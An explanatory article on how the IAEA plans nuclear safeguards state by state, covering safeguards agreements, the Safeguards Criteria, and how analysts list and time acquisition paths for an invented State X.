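# Acquisition path analysis in IAEA safeguards planning

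## What IAEA safeguards verify, and why they are planned state by state

Acquisition path analysis is a planning method used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. IAEA analysts identify the technically plausible ways a state could obtain nuclear material suitable for a weapon, estimate how long each would take, and use the results to decide what inspectors and information analysts should look for in that state. The method is part of IAEA safeguards, the technical measures the agency uses to verify that states keep their undertakings about nuclear material. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more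 than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Path analysis helps the IAEA decide how to distribute this work within each of some 190 states.

### What the agreements oblige each side to do

Safeguards began as a condition of sale. After the Second World War, states that exported reactors and nuclear material required the buyer to declare a peaceful purpose, and some sent their own inspectors to check, according to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020). The IAEA, founded in 1957, gradually took over these arrangements. Its first procedures, adopted in 1959, covered a single research reactor in Japan that ran on Canadian uranium. The agreements of the following decade likewise covered specific items, such as one reactor or one consignment of fuel.

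The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, shifted safeguards obligations from individual items to the state as a whole. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The state implements this promise through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it reports its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it, describes its facilities and admits inspectors. The IAEA has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of that material, for the sole purpose of verifying that none of it goes into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. If a state breaks its agreement, the Director General reports the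 breach to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which calls on the state to correct it and informs the United Nations Security Council.

Verification is difficult mostly because a comprehensive agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, whether declared or not. Declared material and facilities are those that the state has reported. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines undeclared material and activities as those that the state had a duty to report and did not. The IAEA must therefore check that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Inspectors can check correctness by counting, weighing and sampling the material in the state's records, but they have no records of what the state left out.

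The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists three generic objectives that follow from this scope. They are the same for every state with a comprehensive agreement:

- to detect any diversion of declared nuclear material at declared facilities, or at the smaller declared sites that the IAEA calls locations outside facilities;
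- to detect any undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at those declared places;
- to detect any undeclared nuclear material or activities in the state as a whole.

Diversion here means taking material out of peaceful use, whether for a weapon or for a purpose the IAEA cannot establish. The IAEA uses the term misuse for undeclared production at a declared place. For example, the operator of an inspected reactor might use it to make plutonium without reporting it. Undeclared activities elsewhere in the state are the hardest to find, because inspectors do not know where to look.

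In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements in force, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic news report on the IAEA's yearly statement. The other eight have narrower agreements of two types, neither of which covers the state's whole nuclear programme. Three states, including India and Pakistan, have item-specific agreements, which descend from early supply arrangements and cover only the material, facilities and equipment they name. The IAEA's objectives under these agreements are to detect diversion of that material and misuse of those items. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements. The NPT does not oblige them to accept safeguards, but they have offered some or all of their civil facilities for inspection, partly to address concern that inspections would put other countries' nuclear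 industries at a commercial disadvantage. The IAEA selects from the facilities offered, and its only objective there is to detect any withdrawal of material from safeguards that the agreement does not permit.

### The Safeguards Criteria

Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA wrote down what its inspectors should do at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly. The resulting Safeguards Criteria are based on three numbers: an amount, a time and a probability.

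The significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the IAEA cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive device. It differs from a critical mass because it allows for losses when a state converts and shapes the material. The timeliness goal is the period within which inspectors should detect the abrupt diversion of one significant quantity. IAEA staff derived it from the steps a state would need to turn the diverted material into a weapon-usable form and their estimated duration. The closer the material already is to that form, the shorter the goal. "Direct-use" material could go into an explosive device without further enrichment or time in a reactor, whereas "indirect-use" material would need one or the other first. Irradiated material, such as spent reactor fuel, falls in between because a state would first have to separate the plutonium from it chemically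 (reprocessing).

| Material | Examples | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-use, unirradiated | Separated plutonium; high enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Direct-use, irradiated | Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Indirect-use | Low enriched uranium; natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235; 10 tonnes of natural uranium | One year |

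The probability, or detection level, is the chance that inspectors would notice if a state had diverted the material. The Criteria set it at low (20%), medium (50%) or high (90%), depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection, with the higher levels for direct-use material.

A small calculation illustrates how many checks each detection level requires. Suppose a store holds 100 identical items, a state would have to empty ten of them to collect one significant quantity, and a check always reveals an emptied item. An inspector who checks *n* items at random has a chance of 1 − C(90, *n*)/C(100, *n*) of finding at least one of the ten, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* items from *a*. The 20% level requires three checks, the 50% level seven, and the 90% level twenty. The timeliness goal then determines how often the inspector has to repeat the checks.

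The Criteria had the merit of treating similar facilities alike. The IAEA says they also rested on the assumption that any state might have every capability needed to turn diverted material into a weapon-usable form, regardless of what was known about that state. This is a prudent starting point for an inspectorate with little information, but it is expensive, because a country with one power reactor and no sign of a reprocessing industry receives the inspections designed for a country that has both.

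The IAEA later identified a second weakness. Its staff had derived the Criteria by working out which diversion paths were possible at each kind of facility and what inspectors would need to detect on each path, but the published Criteria listed only the resulting activities. Without the objectives in front of them, inspectors came to concentrate on completing the list. A more serious limit was that the Criteria applied only to declared facilities, so inspectors could carry out every activity on the list while a state built an undeclared plant elsewhere.

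### From Iraq to the state-level concept

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and received inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War it became clear that it had run a clandestine weapons programme that the IAEA had failed to detect. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), a report by the Director General to the Board, linked this failure to the long-standing practice of concentrating safeguards on what states themselves declared. The clause that applies safeguards to all nuclear material had already given the IAEA the right to look further, and the Board reaffirmed that right in 1992. In 1993, when North Korea's first declaration of its material was in question, the Board called it essential to verify that the declaration was both correct and complete.

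At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a reform effort called Programme 93+2. Some of its measures needed no new authority, such as using satellite imagery and taking environmental samples, which can pick up the minute traces that nuclear work leaves on surfaces and in dust. Others needed the consent of states, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model text for an additional protocol. A state that concludes one gives the IAEA information about its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, about related research that involves no nuclear material, and about the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors gain access at short notice to any building on a nuclear site and may take environmental samples well away from declared locations. The protocol gives the IAEA better means of checking the part of the comprehensive agreement that had gone largely unchecked, without enlarging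 what that agreement covers.

When a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, a yearly finding that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. It first drew this conclusion in 1999. For 2025, El Balad reports that 138 states had both and that 75 of them received the broader conclusion. For the other 63, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed, and could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful activities.

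The broader conclusion also allows the IAEA to inspect some declared facilities less intensively. Diverted spent fuel is of little use to a state that has nowhere to process it, so it is less of a concern once the IAEA is satisfied that no undeclared plant exists. The IAEA calls this adjusted combination of measures integrated safeguards. Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* reports that the United Arab Emirates has received the broader conclusion for a fourth consecutive year, which allows the IAEA to apply integrated safeguards there.

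From 2001 the IAEA wrote a separate plan, called a state-level approach, for each state under integrated safeguards. These early plans were less individual than the name suggests, because the IAEA still based them mainly on the Safeguards Criteria, at reduced levels, and assembled them from model approaches for each type of facility. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) therefore count integrated safeguards and the "state-level concept" as two stages in the history of the system. The state-level concept, a term the IAEA first used in its safeguards report for 2004, means planning safeguards around a state's nuclear and nuclear-related activities and capabilities as a whole, within the limits of its agreement, instead of adding up the requirements for each facility.

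The IAEA had two reasons to plan state by state, and they sometimes conflict. Iraq had shown that the agency needed to look beyond declared sites. Its work at declared sites was also growing. In the five years before the 2014 report, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by 14%, and 136 more facilities and other locations came under them, without a matching rise in the IAEA's resources. Planning by state could free resources for the wider search by cutting routine inspections where they added little. It also meant that two states with identical reactors might see different numbers of inspectors. When the Director General presented the concept to the Board in 2013, member states had enough questions and objections that the Secretariat, the IAEA's staff, held six technical meetings with them in the first seven months of 2014.

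The supplementary document of August 2014 came out of those meetings. In it the IAEA extended the concept to states with all three types of agreement and affirmed that it created no new rights or obligations for either side. It also confined the facts that may distinguish one state from another to a closed list of six "state-specific factors":

- the type of agreement in force and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn;
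- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities;
- the technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that accounts for nuclear material;
- the IAEA's ability to use particular measures in the state, such as short-notice inspections;
- the nature and scope of the state's cooperation with the IAEA;
- the IAEA's experience of applying safeguards there.

At that point 53 states had state-level approaches, all of them under integrated safeguards. In 2020, Carlson and colleagues still considered the change from planning by facility to planning by state incomplete. The IAEA had by then begun revising the procedure, and it finished the revision in 2024.

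### What acquisition path analysis covers

A plan for a whole state must replace the Criteria's assumption that every state can do everything, and it does so with acquisition path analysis. The IAEA defines this analysis as a structured method for analysing the plausible paths by which, from a technical point of view, a state could acquire nuclear material suitable for a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device. An acquisition path is a sequence of steps that ends with one significant quantity of such material in metallic form.

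In the glossary's short example, a state diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it at a declared facility without declaring the reprocessing, and converts the product to plutonium metal at an undeclared location. These steps are a diversion, a misuse and an undeclared activity, one for each of the generic objectives. An inspector at the reactor could detect only the loss of the fuel, and whether that loss is urgent depends on what else the state can do, so the state has to be the unit of analysis.

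An acquisition path ends when the state has nuclear material in metal form. Designing a device, building its non-nuclear parts and assembling it fall outside the analysis, because safeguards agreements define the IAEA's task in terms of nuclear material. An estimate of how long a path would take is therefore not an estimate of how long it would take to make a weapon.

The analysis also involves no judgement about whether a state intends to follow any path, a point the IAEA repeats in the 2013 report, the 2014 report and the glossary. A country with a large and entirely peaceful nuclear industry will tend to have more and shorter paths than a country with a single research reactor, which reflects its industry rather than any suspicion about it. The analysis identifies the ways a state could acquire the material if it sought to, and does not estimate the probability that it will try.

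In the IAEA's account of the state-specific factors, the path analysis itself takes in a state's nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities. The state's record of cooperation, such as whether it reports on time and helps to resolve anomalies, is considered later, when the IAEA plans and evaluates its activities there. That record can therefore affect the inspection schedule without changing the list of paths.

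For the eight states with narrower agreements, the IAEA uses a related method called diversion path analysis. It identifies ways a state could remove safeguarded material from a particular facility, or misuse the facility or other items under safeguards. In the IAEA's example of a research reactor under an item-specific agreement, the analysis finds four possibilities: diversion of fresh fuel, of fuel in the core or of spent fuel, and undeclared production of plutonium. For a voluntary offer agreement, the analysis covers only how material could leave safeguards at the selected facilities in ways the agreement does not allow. Neither analysis considers what the state could make with the material at another plant, because the IAEA has no mandate to verify the state's programme as a whole. The 2019–2024 revision has not yet covered these agreements. The IAEA plans to turn to them after the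 remaining states with comprehensive agreements, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

In a state with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA turns the path analysis into a schedule of safeguards activities in a fixed sequence. The state evaluation group, the safeguards staff responsible for that state, identifies the paths and the steps in each. It then sets technical objectives, each of which is to detect one particular step, and decides how strongly to pursue each objective. To meet the objectives, it selects safeguards measures that the state's agreement and any additional protocol allow. The IAEA gives the example of a state whose only nuclear facility is a reactor. One plausible path there is to divert spent fuel and reprocess it at an undeclared installation. One technical objective is then to detect activities related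 to undeclared reprocessing, and the measures could include visits under the additional protocol, environmental samples from the state's research institutions, and a review of what the IAEA knows about their research. The group writes the objectives and measures into the state-level approach. It also draws up an annual implementation plan, which schedules the activities for that calendar year and which it can change as results and new information come in.

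## Listing the technically plausible paths

The state evaluation group starts with the list of paths, because its later choice of objectives and measures depends on it. The IAEA has a guide for this work, and Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues (2014), in *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity*, give its four stages:

1. consolidate information about the state's past, present and planned nuclear fuel cycle capabilities and infrastructure;
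2. identify the technically plausible acquisition paths and present them visually;
3. assess the steps along those paths, meaning the state's technical capabilities and the actions it could take;
4. assess the time the state would need to complete each path.

The IAEA reports that under the revised procedure, groups still assess a state's capabilities and the time each path would take, but now use more standardised methods and new software. The first two stages produce the list of paths, and mistakes there are hard to correct later. If the group overlooks a path, it will not estimate how long that path would take or set technical objectives for steps that occur only on that path.

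### Collecting information about the state

The group's members first gather what they know about the state's nuclear facilities, uranium mines, trade in nuclear material and equipment, research, past activities and plans. They add any unresolved anomalies from earlier evaluations and bring in other contributors when needed.

Much of this information comes from the state's declarations and from inspections. The rest comes largely from open sources. In *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, Renda, Kim and colleagues sort these sources into technical and official literature, news and social media, satellite and ground-level images, and trade data. Third parties such as national intelligence agencies or whistle-blowers may also contribute.

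How much the group relies on open sources depends first on the state's agreements. Renda and colleagues consider open sources the main source of information on uranium mines, the equipment trade and research without nuclear material when the state has no additional protocol. If a protocol is in force, the group uses open sources to check the state's declarations.

The available evidence also depends on whether the activity is declared. To judge whether a state could divert material from a declared facility, the group needs to know the quantities and forms of material and the plant's design, which verified declarations provide. For an undeclared plant, it has to infer the state's knowledge and industrial base from publications, trade records and images. Renda and colleagues find that open sources contribute most to the analysis of undeclared activities but may also be least reliable there.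 Analysts have to search through a lot of material to find the small fraction that is useful.

### The Physical Model

To turn this information into a set of paths, the group has to know which processes convert which nuclear materials into which others. The IAEA collects that knowledge in the Physical Model, an internal reference work on the nuclear fuel cycle. It has a volume for each major stage of the cycle, with chapters on the alternative processes for that stage (Feldman and Reed, 2017, *Updating the Physical Model for Open Source Analysis*). The IAEA first drafted it in the late 1990s as part of Programme 93+2 and relies largely on experts from member states to keep it up to date.

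The Physical Model gives groups doing path analysis a common description of the fuel cycle. Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA*, point out that without it each group might devise its own, and the results would be less consistent from one state to the next. A group can instead start from the same general description for every state and add what it knows about the state in question.

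For each process, the Physical Model also lists indicators, which are the equipment, materials and techniques associated with that process. IAEA staff and consultants rate each indicator as strong, medium or weak. Renda and colleagues explain that a strong indicator is necessary and sufficient for the activity, a medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither. Reed and Feldman describe the rating as a measure of how specific an item is to one process.

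The two accounts have different consequences when an indicator is missing. A state that lacks a necessary item cannot carry out the process, but it may be able to do without an item that is only highly specific to the process, because the process may have other ways of working. Even on the first account, the group would need to know that the state lacks the item, not just that nobody has seen it there. Reed and Feldman propose rating separately how essential each indicator is, so that analysts do not have to infer this from its specificity.

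### Kinds of step, and which ones remain

Mummah (2025), in *State-Level Nuclear Fuel Cycle Simulations for International Safeguards Applications*, a doctoral dissertation, distinguishes four kinds of step from which an analyst can build any path:

- diversion, either from a facility or from a shipment between facilities;
- misuse of a declared facility;
- undeclared import of nuclear material from another state;
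- undeclared processing or production of material at a facility the state has not declared.

Renda and colleagues, who follow the IAEA's guidance, count a fifth kind, which lets a path begin at a mine: the domestic production of uranium or thorium not yet pure enough for making fuel or enrichment.

The state's declared fuel cycle largely determines which diversions and misuses go on the list. Diversion requires declared material, and misuse requires a declared facility capable of the unreported work. A country without a reactor, for example, has no spent fuel to divert and no reactor to misuse. Undeclared import and undeclared processing need no declared facility, so the group has to decide whether to list them on some other basis.

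The group separates feasible steps from plausible ones. A step is feasible if the technology for it exists, regardless of which state is under study. The group starts with the declared facilities and uses the Physical Model to add the processes that would complete a path. It then assesses whether the state could carry them out. In the guidance that Renda and colleagues quote, a path is technically plausible if the state could use it to acquire at least one significant quantity of weapon-usable material within five years.

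An undeclared facility therefore stays on the list even when the state has no declared facility of the same type. If a state declares no reprocessing plant, the group can rule out the misuse of a declared plant, but not the existence of an undeclared one. It can leave out undeclared reprocessing only if it judges that the state's industry, equipment and knowledge could not produce a working plant in time. A broader conclusion does not remove the step either, because the IAEA takes that conclusion into account when it sets path coverage goals, after it has made the list.

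The plausibility test uses a time limit, but the group does not estimate times properly until the fourth stage, so it has to screen paths with a preliminary estimate. If that estimate understates the state's abilities, the group discards the path before examining it in detail. Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) reviewed the proposed methods alongside historical evidence and concluded that assessments of states' capabilities may be less objective than others had suggested. They called for a sounder basis for deciding what is technically plausible. The revised procedure may have eased the problem, since the IAEA now has a category for paths of five years or more, which suggests that it no longer discards all of them.

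### Three paths for an invented state

State X is an invented country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and three declared facilities. A conversion plant changes uranium from one chemical form to another, a research reactor is used for science and training, and a power reactor produces electricity. State X has declared no reprocessing or enrichment plant. The IAEA's state evaluation group judges that the country could build either within the period of the test, and lists three paths.

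On Path A, State X diverts spent fuel from the power reactor and reprocesses it at an undeclared plant to obtain plutonium. On Path B, it diverts uranium from the conversion plant, makes the uranium into targets (pieces of material meant for irradiation) at an undeclared site, irradiates them in the research reactor without reporting it, and separates the plutonium by undeclared reprocessing. On Path C, it also diverts uranium, then enriches it at an undeclared plant.

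| Step | Kind | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of spent fuel | Diversion | A |
| Diversion of uranium | Diversion | B, C |
| Target manufacture | Undeclared processing | B |
| Irradiation in the research reactor | Misuse | B |
| Reprocessing | Undeclared processing | A, B |
| Enrichment | Undeclared processing | C |

Paths A and B are simplified versions of illustrations in the IAEA's 2014 report. In the IAEA's version of Path A, the state reprocesses the fuel in a hot cell (a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material) at a declared research reactor. That version also has a separate step for converting the plutonium to metal, whereas the paths for State X include this conversion in their last step.

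The three paths have eight steps in total, six of them distinct. Paths B and C both begin with the diversion of uranium, and Paths A and B both end with undeclared reprocessing. An inspector who checks the uranium at the conversion plant therefore covers a step on two paths, as does an analyst who looks for signs of reprocessing. No step occurs on all three paths, so even perfect detection of one step would leave State X with at least one path open.

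### Drawing the graph and reading off the paths

Three paths fit in a short table, but for a larger fuel cycle it is safer to draw a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges), and derive the list of paths from it. Each node stands for a form of nuclear material, and each edge stands for a process or other step that leads from one form to the next. The edges have a direction because irradiating a target is a different activity from making one.

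The graph consists of a set *V* of nodes and a set *E* of triples (*u*, *v*, *s*), where step *s* leads from material *u* to material *v*. The triples include *s* because different steps can join the same two nodes. Each node must also record whether the material is under safeguards, since diversion changes that without changing the material.

State X's graph has eight nodes. The two starting points are declared uranium and declared spent fuel, and the two end points are plutonium metal and high enriched uranium metal. The four intermediate nodes are uranium outside safeguards, uranium targets, irradiated targets, and spent fuel outside safeguards. Seven edges join the nodes. Two of them represent reprocessing, which can start from either spent fuel or irradiated targets.

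A standard procedure called depth-first search finds every path through such a graph. The analyst, or a computer program, starts at one node and follows edges until reaching an end point, then goes back to the most recent node with an edge still untried. For State X the search runs as follows:

1. From declared uranium, the only edge is diversion, which leads to uranium outside safeguards. Two edges leave that node.
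2. The first leads to targets, then to irradiated targets and then to plutonium metal. This is Path B.
3. Going back, the search finds no untried edge until it returns to uranium outside safeguards. The second edge there is enrichment, which leads to high enriched uranium metal. This is Path C.
4. With nothing left to try from declared uranium, the search starts again at declared spent fuel. Diversion and then reprocessing lead to plutonium metal, which is Path A.

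A real list is longer, and the number of paths grows faster than the number of edges in the graph. Suppose State X could also import uranium without reporting it, produce uranium from its own ore, and reprocess either spent fuel or irradiated targets in a hot cell at its research reactor. These possibilities add four edges. State X now has three ways to obtain uranium outside safeguards. In each case it could enrich the uranium, or irradiate it and reprocess the targets in either of two places, which makes nine paths. It could also reprocess diverted spent fuel in either place, which adds two more. The list has grown from three paths to eleven, and someone compiling it by hand could easily miss one.

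Mummah automated this work with a program called Trailmap, an extension of the fuel cycle simulator Cyclus. She draws the graph the other way round, with facilities as nodes and materials as edges, because Cyclus models individual facilities. For each material that a facility can take in, Trailmap links the facility to every other facility that could supply it. The user can add an imaginary customer for weapon-usable material, so that any path ending at this customer is an acquisition path. This layout suits a state whose facilities the analyst can name, but using material forms as nodes is more convenient for undeclared steps, where the analyst knows what the state would have to produce but not where.

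If a state reprocesses spent fuel and returns the recovered material to its reactors, the graph contains a loop, and a search that can revisit nodes could follow it forever. Depth-first search for simple paths avoids this by never visiting a node twice on one path, but it misses any route on which material goes around the loop once before the state diverts it. Mummah finds the loops separately and inserts each one into the paths that meet it. Her program cannot yet handle a route that combines overlapping loops. State X has no such loop, but a country with a large recycling industry might have several.

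### How the list can go wrong

The search is mechanical, so two analysts with the same graph will get the same list. Analysts use their judgement when they build the graph. Mummah hopes to reduce the role of expert opinion in path analysis, but acknowledges that her program still needs experts to gather and interpret its input, including information about possible undeclared facilities.

The group has to judge how finely to divide the steps, because it may lose a chance of detection if they are too coarse. State X's graph combines reprocessing with conversion to metal, whereas the IAEA's illustration separates them, so conversion has its own technical objective. Grouping facilities has a similar effect. According to Mummah, an analysis tool built at Los Alamos National Laboratory represents each part of the fuel cycle as a fleet, so it cannot show whether one reactor is a better starting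 point than another.

Too much detail can leave the group with hundreds of paths that differ only in ways no inspector could act on. This can happen if the group divides a step into alternatives, for example by giving each possible enrichment process its own edge, because doing so multiplies the number of paths that contain the step. Dividing a step into successive parts only makes the paths longer. It is reasonable to use one edge for different versions of a step if they would leave the same evidence and call for the same safeguards measures.

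Leaving out a capability does more damage, because the omission isn't visible in the finished list. If the group wrongly decided that State X could not build a reprocessing plant, the search would return only Path C, and the result would look complete. The evidence for such decisions can be thin. Renda and colleagues note in their paper on open sources that a state's technical literature may contain little about its capabilities if the relevant skills belong to industrial staff, who have few reasons to publish.

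A list can also go out of date as a state trains specialists, buys equipment or opens new facilities. The IAEA reassesses each state's ability to develop enrichment, reactors and reprocessing at intervals that depend on the performance targets for that state. Mummah suggests building change into the model. In a simulation that runs over time, a capability that a state is still developing can appear as a facility that starts work only after an estimated delay, which makes the assumption about timing explicit.

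The last weakness is in the Physical Model itself. According to Reed and Feldman, the IAEA updated only selected volumes in the 2000s, and as of 2021 the model still dealt mainly with processes operating at industrial scale. An undeclared activity could be much smaller, or still in research or construction. Reed and Feldman therefore propose arranging the material by phase, from development through operation to closure, and adding generic development timelines.

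New technology makes it more important to update the Physical Model regularly. The IAEA reported in 2025 that it was preparing to safeguard molten salt reactors, pebble bed reactors and pyroprocessing plants, among others. Some of these handle nuclear material in forms not found in conventional fuel cycles. The Physical Model makes analyses consistent, but if it lacks a form of material or a process, every group that relies on it will tend to leave out the same paths.

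### Why states chose uranium or plutonium

State X's list contains paths to both uranium and plutonium, and the path analysis does not predict which a state would prefer. Other studies have examined that question. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten states that had pursued nuclear weapons, focusing on the period before each had developed its first. It built on a 1994 study by Joel Ullom, which briefly examined the motives of 13 states.

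The United States worked on both uranium and plutonium because nobody yet knew which would succeed, and the Soviet Union did so because it was determined to master the same technologies. South Africa pursued only uranium. Sweden, Israel and India pursued only plutonium in the period studied. Pakistan, North Korea, Iraq and Iran began with plutonium or with both, and later shifted towards uranium.

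Grape and colleagues found that relations with other countries explained these choices better than most of the other factors they examined. France supplied Israel with a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and Canada supplied India with a reactor, which favoured plutonium. Pakistan turned to uranium after the metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole information on enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands. North Korea and Iran did so after receiving centrifuge technology through Khan's network. Iraq switched to uranium after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

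Neither the intended delivery system nor the secrecy of the programme seems to have had much effect on the choice. Grape and colleagues conclude that domestic uranium resources influenced it in only one case. Their evidence is not entirely clear, because their summary table lists uranium resources as a reason for Sweden's choice, while their discussion includes Sweden among the states where such resources were not a reason. Ten programmes, several still partly secret, are a small basis for general rules, and Grape and colleagues emphasise how much each depended on its own circumstances.

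Three of the four states that changed direction did so after receiving enrichment technology from abroad. An analyst listing paths based only on what those states could develop by themselves might have left out the route they eventually took, or judged it too slow to be plausible. Information about trade and technical contacts therefore belongs in the first stage of the analysis, even for a country with little nuclear industry.

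A lack of historical precedent is a poor reason to remove a path, however. Sweden, North Korea, Iraq and Iran all tried to use civil nuclear programmes to hide military ones, but according to Grape and colleagues, none of them used a civil power reactor to obtain plutonium. Path A therefore looks like the least likely of State X's three paths. Grape and colleagues still keep it on the list because State X has the spent fuel and could build the plant.

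## Estimating how long each path would take

In the fourth stage of the analysis, the state evaluation group estimates each path length, the time the state would need to complete the path. A state might be able to complete one path in a year but need a decade for another. The IAEA later considers path lengths when deciding how much effort to spend on detecting each path.

The timeliness goals in the Safeguards Criteria count only the time after a diversion and assume that the state already has every plant it needs. The spent fuel at State X's power reactor therefore has a goal of three months, the same as in a country with a large reprocessing industry. A path length also includes the time a state would need to build what it lacks. State X has no declared reprocessing plant, so its shortest path takes nearly three years on the invented figures used below.

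### How the IAEA builds an estimate

In its July 2024 report to its General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, the IAEA lists three parts of the estimate that it has standardised:

- the method for assessing how long a state would need to develop a fuel cycle capability it does not yet have;
- the assumed capacity of possible undeclared facilities;
- the method for estimating how long undeclared production or processing would take at key declared facilities, meaning reactors, enrichment plants and hot cells capable of reprocessing.

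A state that used an undeclared facility would first have to prepare it and then run it for long enough to process one significant quantity. The running time depends on the plant's capacity. A plant that handles a tenth of a significant quantity each month, for example, needs ten months. The group has to assume a capacity because it cannot measure a plant that may not exist. If one group assumed a small plant and another a large one, two states with the same industry would get different path lengths.

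The IAEA uses a model undeclared facility with standard times for processing one significant quantity. Experts from 13 member states and the European Commission helped define it, according to the IAEA's August 2025 report. The 13 include France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, four of the five nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA does not give the standard times in either report.

The same experts specified what a state would need to build and operate undeclared facilities: industrial infrastructure, essential equipment, knowledge and related technology. The group can compare these requirements with what it learned about the state in the first stage of the analysis. An input the state already has adds little or no time, while a missing one adds the time the state would need to make, buy or learn it. If the state can work on several missing inputs at once, preparation takes as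 long as the slowest one. Faster progress on knowledge alone would then shorten the path only if knowledge were the slowest input.

The group estimates the time needed to misuse a declared facility from that facility's technical features, rather than from the model used for undeclared plants. It can do this because the facility already exists and inspectors have verified its design. Two research reactors of different sizes can therefore have different misuse times. Many paths need both methods. On State X's Path B, the group would estimate the irradiation time from the research reactor's features and the reprocessing time from the model facility.

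### Three classes of path length

The IAEA sorts paths into three classes by their estimated length. A near-term path takes at most two years, a long-term path takes at least five, and any path in between is medium-term.

Broad classes suit rough estimates. The group does not have to defend a difference between 34 and 37 months, because both are medium-term. The disadvantage is that a small difference near a boundary can change a path's class. A path of 59 months is medium-term, as is one of 25 months, but a path of 60 months is long-term.

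The estimate also depends on how current the information behind it is, because it measures the time from the state's known capabilities to the finished material. A state that had already started an undeclared plant without the IAEA's knowledge would need less time than its path length suggests.

### State X's path lengths

The figures for State X are all invented. Preparation takes 30 months for reprocessing, 12 for target manufacture and 66 for enrichment. Once everything is ready, processing takes 4 months on Path A, 19 on Path B and 13 on Path C. The processing time covers every activity after preparation, including the irradiation on Path B, and diversion adds no time.

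Path B is the only path that requires two preparations, because State X needs a place to make targets and a plant to reprocess them. If State X works on both at once, it can begin processing when the one that takes longer is ready.

| Path | Preparation | Processing | Path length | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: spent fuel, reprocessing | 30 | 4 | 34 | Medium term |
| B: targets, irradiation, reprocessing | 30 (12 for targets at the same time) | 19 | 49 | Medium term |
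| C: uranium, enrichment | 66 | 13 | 79 | Long term |

Preparation takes up 88% of the time on Path A, 61% on Path B and 84% on Path C. The totals therefore depend less on the assumed capacity of an undeclared plant than on preparation time. If halving the enrichment plant's assumed capacity doubled all 13 months of processing on Path C, the path would take 92 months and stay in the same class.

Path C also shows a problem with the five-year plausibility test. The group listed the path after a preliminary estimate that State X could build an enrichment plant within five years, but the fuller estimate is 66 months for the preparation alone. Under the older guidance, the group would now have grounds to remove the path. With the long-term class, the group can keep it.

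Inspectors may have only 4 months to notice missing spent fuel on Path A, although the path takes 34 months. State X has no use for the fuel until its reprocessing plant is ready, so it could wait until month 30 to divert it. Any earlier sign would have to come from the preparation of the plant. Two paths of equal length can therefore give inspectors very different opportunities for detection, depending on which steps take up the time.

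### When preparations overlap

The length of Path B depends on the assumption that State X prepares for target manufacture and reprocessing at the same time. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two preparation times and *q* the processing time. If the preparations overlap completely, the path length is

*L* = max(*p*₁, *p*₂) + *q* = 30 + 19 = 49 months.

If State X completes one preparation before it starts the other, the length is

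*L* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *q* = 30 + 12 + 19 = 61 months.

Path B has moved from medium term to long term, although the group has learned nothing new about State X's equipment or skills and has not changed the time for any step. An assumption about overlap can be enough to change a path's class. Paths A and C have only one preparation each, so their lengths stay the same.

If the two preparations partly overlap, by *m* months, Path B takes 61 − *m* months, so an overlap of two months is enough to make it medium-term again. The path counts as long-term only if State X does almost all the work in sequence.

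Whether a state could prepare two facilities at once depends on its resources. A country with a large nuclear industry might have a separate team for each, while one with a small industry might need the same few specialists for both. Full overlap is the cautious assumption because it gives the shorter time estimate. The IAEA does not specify in its 2024 or 2025 report how groups should treat overlap. If its internal guidance leaves the choice to them, two groups could use identical standard times and still put the same path in different classes.

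### The Joint Research Centre's critique

Before the IAEA began its revision, researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, questioned whether anyone could estimate these times objectively. In their 2015 review, Renda and colleagues had the same doubts about completion times as about assessments of capability. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) warned more strongly that the estimates can be "fraught with uncertainty and subject to bias".

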